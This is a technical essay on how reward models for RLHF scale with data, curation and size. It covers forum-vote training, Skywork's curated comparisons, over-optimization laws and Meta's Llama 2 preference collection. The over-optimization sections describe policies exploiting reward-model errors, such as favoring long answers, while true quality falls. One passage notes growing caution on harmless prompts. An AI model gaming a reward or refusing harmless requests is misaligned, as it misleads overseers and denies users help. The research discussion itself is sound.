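On near ties the models did little better than chance. Labelers also agreed with one another less on similar answers, so some of these errors belong to the labels. Suppose that most people would prefer one answer in each pair, that the reward model picks it with probability $a$, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels point the other way. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

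$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a perfect reward model scores only 60%, and increasing $a$ from 80% to 90% raises the measured score from 56% to 58%. A flat curve on close pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has stopped learning. The formula also assumes that each pair has a right answer, which may not be true of a near tie.

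A reward model's measured accuracy depends just as much on the choice of test. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness pairs and 80.0% on Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset.

Touvron and colleagues used the strength ratings in training too, by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

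Setting a larger margin for stronger preferences pushes a reward model to score clearly different answers further apart. This improved one helpfulness model mainly on pairs that were easier to separate.

Reward models can still learn from data with many random labeling errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated by people, after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half of them were arbitrary, and 53.2% when all of them were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that one formula fitted the gains well at different levels of label noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but more labels reinforce a consistent bias, such as labelers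 favoring longer answers whatever their content.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues extended the range roughly tenfold by using votes on public forums, which need no paid labelers. They first trained a 7B model on 800,000 comparisons from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Stack Exchange gave the best results on all five benchmarks, and its mathematics section alone worked about as well as the whole site.

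The size of the vote gap between paired replies made little difference to benchmark scores, although a gap of one or two net votes seems like a noisy label. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart averaged 70.3% over the five benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for pairs at least 11 votes apart.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange comparisons. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test as the training data grew.

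| Kind of judgment | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers, such as a fluent reply that is off topic or contains a planted error | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Answers that can be checked, in mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement on any of six tests | Weak fall on two tests, rise on some harder ones | Falls on all six tests |
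| Subjective preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The pattern for checkable answers makes sense if recognizing a correct proof requires some mathematical knowledge. Forum votes are unlikely to give a 1.5B reward model that knowledge, but they can teach a 72B model to use what it learned in pretraining.

The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. The team suggests that the model had learned a more general representation of preference, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

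The flat subjective curves are harder to explain, but Wang and colleagues attribute them partly to style. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. Its accuracy was 82% almost from the start on pairs where the preferred reply was longer, but began at 57% where the preferred reply was shorter. Accuracy on the second group rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, without falling on the first. The model's predictions tracked length more closely than the votes did, and this gap shrank with more data and more parameters.

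A reward model that relies less on length will lose points on a test whose judges like long answers. To correct for this, the team combined the reward model's score with four measures of style (length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages) and fitted the combination to the test labels. After this correction, the 72B model generally outperformed the 7B model on subjective tests, but still not on GPT-4's preferences.

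But the correction did not produce a downward trend with more training data. It also hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, which trained annotators had labeled, and that curve was flat too. So length and formatting can explain why the larger model's advantage was hidden, but not why more forum votes failed to help. The team suspects that Stack Exchange users and the test judges disagree about other things too. Stack Exchange users reward precise answers to technical questions, and there is no reason to expect their votes to show what people like in a short story or personal advice.

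More data also worsened some safety test results. Late in training, the loss began to rise on harmless prompts that look harmful, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing caution.

### Adding human comparisons to the forum data

Forum votes might still be a useful starting point for a reward model that then learns from better labels. Wang and colleagues tested this with 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from RLHFlow. They call all three human preference data, though models labelled UltraFeedback. The table shows the 72B model's accuracy without and with earlier training on forum votes, after the correction for style. The middle column averages five tests.

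| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot users' choices | Checkable answers | Deliberately flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.5% → 70.8% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.0% → 71.6% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 73.5% → 74.8% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

For checkable answers, the forum data added 5.3 points when there were 7,000 further comparisons but only 1.3 when there were 800,000. The 7B model instead gained about one point at every dataset size. The paper's larger figures are relative to the starting score. For example, a 14% improvement on one coding test was a rise from 60.8% to 69.3%.

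A reward model trained on 15 million forum votes and then 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons scored 70.8% on checkable answers, while one trained only on 800,000 RLHFlow comparisons scored 73.5%. The three datasets differ in source and labeling as well as size, so these results don't show how performance changes with the amount of data.

### A very large model with 10,000 examples

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has far more parameters but was trained on far less preference data, about 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), HelpSteer2 has 10,679 prompts with two answers each, and every answer is rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) define each step of the rating scale. For helpfulness, a 4 means the answer fully meets the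 spirit of the request, and a 0 means it misses the point completely.

Unlike a comparison's label, these ratings record how good each answer was and in what respect, and the 10,679 prompts yield about 107,000 of them. NVIDIA replaced the base model's output layer with one that predicts the five attributes, $\hat{a}_1$ to $\hat{a}_5$, and took a weighted sum as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\,\hat{a}_k(x,y)$$

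Separate ratings for helpfulness and verbosity help the model avoid treating a long answer as a good one.

The model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 84.7%. Its lead was widest on the difficult chat examples, where it scored 87.1%. On a group of older preference datasets it scored 67.4%, below GPT-4o's 72.6%. NVIDIA attributed the lower score to not having trained the model on those datasets.

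NVIDIA credited Nemotron's RewardBench score to the base model, the dataset and the method together. An 8B model trained on HelpSteer2 in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, with around a fortieth of Nemotron's parameters, scored about eight points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much the base model contributed. The two teams trained their models differently, so size may not account for the whole gap.

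Model size sometimes made much less difference. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2 on preference data from the company Skywork. The resulting reward model scored 66.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can spot small errors despite differences in style. Skywork's own 27B Gemma model, trained on the same data, scored 67.6%.

### Small models with 26 million comparisons

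Skywork later took the opposite approach to NVIDIA's. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025; not the Deita team) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, kept 26 million after curation, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares some of them with NVIDIA's model and the best earlier open model. The scores on chatbot users' choices and checkable answers come from PPE, the benchmark Wang and colleagues used, but without their correction for style.

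| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot users' choices | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 69.5% | – | – |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1% | 75.4% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2% | 74.4% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3% | 78.7% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4% | 81.6% | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7% | 82.6% | 70.6% | 75.1% |
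| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

The 0.6B model has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as NVIDIA's model, yet it scored only seven points lower on RewardBench and five points higher on RM-Bench. RM-Bench is probably the better guide, because Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. Overlap with training data is another reason for caution. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork had to remove 4,957 comparisons from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Before training on the new dataset, Liu and colleagues removed comparisons that overlapped with their test prompts.

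### Curated and uncurated comparisons

In the first of Skywork's two curation stages, people labeled a small set of response pairs under a detailed protocol, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. The team trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from a pool of public comparisons with unverified labels. A group of language models then judged those pairs again, with human-verified examples in the prompt. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million comparisons.

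The second stage was automatic. The team trained another reward model only on human-verified labels and used it, together with the best first-stage model and the language-model judges, to decide which of the remaining comparisons to keep. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, under 2% of the final training set.

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on successive rounds of first-stage data, with and without curation, to separate the effect of curation from the effect of quantity. The scores are averages over the benchmarks.

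| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No curation | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Filtered by models, without human guidance | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0% | 83.0% |

Adding another 12 million uncurated comparisons in the second stage produced a model no better than the starting model, but with curation, the second stage brought the largest gains of all. A reward model trained on all the main public preference datasets combined averaged 68.9%, half a point below the best of the models trained on each dataset alone.

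Performance rose quickly at the start of the final training run. After training on about 290,000 comparisons, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-comparison mixture, an 8B model had passed the best earlier 70B model. The other 98% may still help, but most users of a reward model would probably get much of the benefit from a few hundred thousand carefully checked comparisons.

Human labels helped more when annotators had more information and tools. Filtering by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points to a baseline score of 71.0%. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also saw a description of the task and what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points under the full protocol with tools. This fits Meta's results on close calls, since annotators who can run the code or look up the fact have to guess on fewer pairs.

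Some of the improvement may come from leaving out hard cases. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better, and followed written guidelines instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. They also noticed that the test pairs in several benchmarks had unusually clear winners, which would favor a reward model trained on clear cases.

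Curated labels can also transfer the abilities of larger judges to a small reward model. Language models supplied many of Skywork's labels. When Liu and colleagues combined those models' votes on the benchmarks, the combined votes averaged 86.0%, while the 8B Llama reward model averaged 85.8%. A developer without access to such expensive judges therefore could not expect the same return from 26 million comparisons.

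A newer method weights comparisons to suit one kind of judgment at a time. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave each training comparison a weight and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on a small, trusted set. The training data were 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, and the trusted set contained science, mathematics and coding comparisons. The weights cut a 0.5B model's loss on held-out examples by 15%, to 0.578. This implies a loss of about 0.68 without the weights, barely below the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. The Arena data therefore contained useful information about technical answers, but ordinary training on all the comparisons made little use of it.

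### Size, quantity and curation by kind of judgment

More parameters help most when judging an answer takes knowledge. Trained on the same 800,000 RLHFlow comparisons and no forum data, Wang and colleagues' 72B model beat their 7B model by 5.2 points on checkable answers but by only 2.0 on chatbot users' choices. As with demonstrations, the choice of base model could matter more than its size. On Skywork's data, Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 8B by 8.3 points on checkable answers and 6.7 on users' choices. Each gap was larger than the gain on the same test from increasing Qwen3's size from 0.6B to 8B.

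More comparisons help a reward model stop relying on shortcuts. Longer answers are better often enough that a model learns to prefer them first, and it needs many counterexamples to learn when that preference is wrong. That would explain why the loss on deliberately flawed answers kept falling at every model size, even with unfiltered forum votes. A reward model that starts with explicit criteria may need far fewer examples. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another judges the answers against it. The judge improved up to about 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000.

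For subjective preferences, who labeled the data matters more than how many labels there are. Among the public datasets that Liu and colleagues tested separately, 100,000 Arena votes gave the highest accuracy at predicting chatbot users' choices, 69.4%, which is unsurprising because that test also consists of Arena votes. The reward model trained on those votes averaged only 61.7% across all seven benchmarks. Skywork's curated mixture raised accuracy on users' choices to 77.3% and also did well on the other benchmarks, but it included Arena votes, so it doesn't show that curation can make up for a lack of labels from the people whose preferences the test measures.

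These results all measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers, but a more accurate judge is not always better to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges trained to reason before deciding were more accurate than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained against the reasoning judges usually wrote worse.

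## What a better reward model adds to the assistant

Reward models in the Llama 2 and WorldPM studies became more accurate on many tests as developers added comparisons and parameters. But in several experiments, only a small part of this improvement carried over to the policy.

### Over-optimization

Each RLHF update makes high-scoring answers more likely. At first these are mostly the better answers, so quality rises with the score. But some answers score well because of the reward model's errors, such as overrating long answers, and training makes those more likely too. The policy also drifts away from the kinds of answers in the comparison data, where the reward model is most reliable. The reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

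Best-of-N sampling can have the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, at 0.23, and a sentence about a tornado highest among 100, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judgment, scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, though. Among 30,000 answers, the small model scored one describing a pothole highest, and the larger model scored that answer slightly above the sponge.

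The larger model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which the researchers called the gold reward model. They used it because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

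$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from that policy. The gain rises more steeply with a larger $\alpha$, and the proxy's errors undo it sooner with a larger $\beta$. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

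The distance for best-of-N follows from $N$ alone. Rank all the answers the policy might give by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that a particular answer beats. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the distance between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

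For $N = 16$, the formula gives $\ln 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL distance with natural logarithms), so $d$ is about 1.35. For $N = 60{,}000$, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, it gives 10.0 nats, so $d$ is 3.16. Sampling 3,750 times as many answers therefore increases $d$ by a factor of only 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. If a policy often repeats itself, the 16 draws include fewer distinct answers and the true distance is smaller than the formula gives.

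### Reward-model size, comparisons and policy size

With larger proxy reward models, $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed. A larger proxy therefore let reinforcement learning continue further before quality fell, and raised peak quality. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. For long reasoning demonstrations, by contrast, repeating a small set worked better than adding examples.

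Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from the same reward model. Both reached their peak gold score at nearly the same distance, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

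Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. The formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### A formula for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how their coefficients depended on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives a limit that includes it:

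$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL distance the policy may move, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers. $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and it stands for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The policy can't move far enough to favor the best answers if $K$ is small, and the developer doesn't know which answers are best if $M$ is small. The tighter limit sets the maximum gain.

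To test the formula, the researchers had a 70B reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

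The results clearly rule out the two faster forms of growth, but for the smallest proxy they barely separate the square-root-logarithmic curve from a logarithmic one. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the logarithmic curve fitted the 0.6B results slightly better. The evidence for the square-root-logarithmic curve is stronger for the larger proxies with clean labels.

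On the new curve, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would add about four fifths as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, if the curve holds beyond the range tested.

The older law describes how the gold score rises and falls with distance for a given reward model. The newer law links the useful distance to the amount of data: $K$ should grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons then justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-N means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers. The newer law gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't model the fall after the peak, so it supplements the older one.

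The experiment increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. The experiment also used no human labels. It selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, which avoids many of the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

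### Gains in the finished assistant

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to train policies against better reward models, then tested those policies. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. They trained 13B and 70B reward models on either UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 comparisons, or a larger mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

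| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 across the tests and scored 46.0 on GSM8K. PPO with even the weakest reward model raised the average by 5.4 points. Replacing the 13B UltraFeedback reward model with the 70B one raised the best-of-16 gain by 4.5 points, but it raised the average after PPO by only 0.6, mostly through better mathematics scores. Training the reward model on the larger data mixture instead of UltraFeedback lowered the average after PPO at both sizes, although it raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by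 almost 19 points. The best-of-16 figures cover only tests with longer answers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the PPO averages.

The 70B reward models helped more when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, the best policy reached 62% on GSM8K. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set did not raise the overall average. In a later trial with Llama 3 8B, adding such prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

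*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found similarly small gains with GLM4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The fine-tuned model averaged 50.7% over five tests of mathematics, science, coding and knowledge. PPO with four sampled answers per prompt raised this to 52.3% with a 9B reward model and 53.5% with a 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the scores were 53.0% and 53.6%, so the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. Best-of-N with the same reward models gave much larger improvements.

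Training the policy on more prompts added little. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores rose steadily, but the policy's mathematics and coding results improved early and then nearly leveled off. The larger reward model also gave worse results for general chat on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test. The researchers suspected that it had fitted noise in the preference labels.

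Larger policies gained less here too. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF as then practiced scaled less well than pretraining. This result doesn't show that larger policies learn less in general, because they start with higher scores and have less to learn from a fixed reward model.

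### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Part of the missing gain comes from a property that accuracy ignores. Suppose that one reward model scores three likely answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives the policy almost no reason to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the difference with reward variance:

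$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The average is over pairs of answers that the policy $\pi$ writes, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. The researchers proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that bound. In a simplified setting, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast.

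The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. Shrinking the gaps between those scores without changing the rankings produced a perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of passes, training on one of these less accurate models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

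Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Variance and accuracy together predicted the early gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94, although this comes from only a handful of reward models. Best-of-N is different because it uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may be one reason better reward models improved best-of-N more than PPO in the experiments above.

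Some reward model errors can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that training can stall around a mediocre answer if the policy already gives it much more often than the best one. Scoring the mediocre answer too low can then speed up learning. The team also built accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted results after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

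Raychev and colleagues show that training against a more accurate judge can end up with a worse policy in creative writing. Training raised a 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained against it climbed to an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for the same time against the untrained judge. A policy trained against a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning peaked at 961. A 32B reference model decided the comparisons, so these ratings are not direct measures of human preference. Increasing the size of the non-reasoning judge improved the policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

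### Where the returns are lost

Some of the benefit of a more accurate reward model is lost when the preference labels favor the wrong answers, because the model learns those errors more accurately too. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 34,269 Arena comparisons, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Around 9,000 comparisons from HelpSteer, which rates separate qualities of each answer, raised the model's overall average about as much as 158,530 comparisons from an older human-labeled dataset.

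A reward model helps the assistant less when it has to judge answers unlike those it learned from. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models was 76.2% accurate on answers from a public dataset but 58.7% accurate on the policy's own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and policy started from different models, or when their training prompts came from different sources. A reward model that tops a benchmark can therefore be a poor choice for a particular assistant.

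Even with a good match, a more accurate reward model may not lead to a policy that gives better answers. In the same study, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. The choice of policy-training prompts can also limit the benefit of a good reward model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers increased the share of newly collected data they used from 10% to 20% or 50%. They attributed the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

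Collecting comparisons in rounds can recover some of the loss, because each new reward model trains on the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \ln k$ to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed constant, but they did not test this prediction. By this formula, four rounds would add twice as much as two, so the timing of comparisons can matter as well as their number.

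## Llama 2 and Llama 3: what Meta collected and why

Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in rounds so that it could train each new reward model on the latest assistant's answers. Touvron and colleagues published the size of every weekly batch and explained why they bought comparisons instead of more demonstrations. By contrast, Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents behind six model families and found that recent ones often leave out how the company collected human feedback.

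### Why Llama 2 stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

The Llama 2 team started with public instruction data but found that many third-party demonstrations lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and paid annotators to write both new prompts and their answers. One annotator asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements. Another asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, then wrote an answer that refused and offered constructive feedback instead.

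Results improved notably with a few thousand of the new examples. Touvron and colleagues judged that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result and stopped at 27,540. They published no scores for either dataset or for any intermediate size. As with LIMA's win over Alpaca, quality changed along with quantity. The team also found that demonstrations from different vendors produced markedly different models, so even the new data varied in quality.

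A comparison of 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model helped settle the matter. The model's answers were often just as good. If a model already writes as well as its annotators, it can learn little from imitating more of their answers. But this was an informal judgment by the model's own developers, who didn't report how many of the 180 answers the model had matched. Even if they had, a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

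Many on the team at first preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration gives a target for every token while a comparison gives only a choice between two answers. They changed their minds for two reasons. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained to imitate all of them learns from their worst answers too. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, whereas people can often recognize a better answer than they could produce. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, still held this view in 2024. The newsletter Interconnects quotes him as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences.

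Demonstrations remained useful for teaching particular behaviors. Touvron and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. Each included the date the question was asked, because the answer depends on it. The team then tried dozens of prompts by hand and found that the model could organize its knowledge by time.

### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

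Meta's annotators produced 5,561 comparisons in the first weekly batch and 249,356 in the last. By then Meta had hired more annotators, and they had become faster with practice. The examples also grew longer, partly because Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns.

| Weekly batches | Comparisons | Share of total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 88,985 | 6% | 547 to 653 |
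| 5 to 8 | 286,744 | 20% | 604 to 670 |
| 9 to 11 | 400,832 | 28% | 675 to 812 |
| 12 to 14 | 641,530 | 45% | 817 to 1,008 |
| All | 1,418,091 | 100% | 799 |

Seven public datasets brought the total to about 2.9 million comparisons. More than two thirds of the public comparisons came from Stack Exchange. No reward model drew evenly on the whole pool. The helpfulness model, for example, used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons but only samples of the safety and public ones. Touvron and colleagues kept the public data because they saw no harm from it and thought it might make it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

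Meta's growing batches show that it expected more comparisons to help, but not how much they helped. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical assistants on, say, 100,000, 300,000 and a million comparisons. Meta ran this kind of test only on reward models, whose accuracy was still rising with the data available. Touvron and colleagues assumed that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the assistant. Ivison and colleagues later found that much of a reward model's improvement could fail to carry over to the assistant trained with it.

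### One round of collection and training

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt. Two variants of the current assistant answered it at different sampling temperatures, so that the answers would differ. The annotator picked the better answer and marked how strongly they preferred it. Some annotators followed helpfulness guidelines, and others followed safety guidelines that called for adversarial prompts.

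Meta then trained new reward models on the enlarged dataset. It sampled several answers to each prompt from the newest 70B assistant, kept the one that the best available reward model scored highest, and used the kept answers as new demonstrations, a method called rejection sampling. It fine-tuned both the 70B model and the smaller models on these demonstrations, so the smaller models learned from answers the largest had written. Meta used the improved assistants to generate answers for the next comparisons.

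Meta produced five successive RLHF versions. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it followed rejection sampling with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ivison and colleagues also used.

The third version of Llama 2-Chat learned only from answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. The company reported considerable improvement but gave no figures.

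Meta tracked progress by the assistant's win rate against ChatGPT, using 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety. When scored by Meta's own reward models, the assistant passed 50% on both after the third version. Those reward models were used to train the assistant, so their scores may have been biased toward it. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the advantage was smaller, but the latest version's win rate was still above 60%.

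People saw less of a difference in a separate test on more than 4,000 helpfulness prompts, in which three raters judged each pair of answers. The finished 70B assistant won 36% of the comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. Its share of wins rose from 36% to 44% when the team removed the general instructions they had placed before ChatGPT's prompts. The test included no coding or reasoning prompts.

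The gains across versions can't be attributed to more preference data alone, because Meta changed several things at once. Each version used more comparisons, but also newer reward models, different prompts and a different pool of sampled answers, and the last one added PPO. Touvron and colleagues checked for over-optimization with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign that the assistant was improving only on their main reward models' scores, and suspected that the regular updates had helped prevent this.

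### Harder choices in later batches

As the assistant improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. The share of comparisons they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to the improvement in the models. They had also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, which may have affected the ratings.

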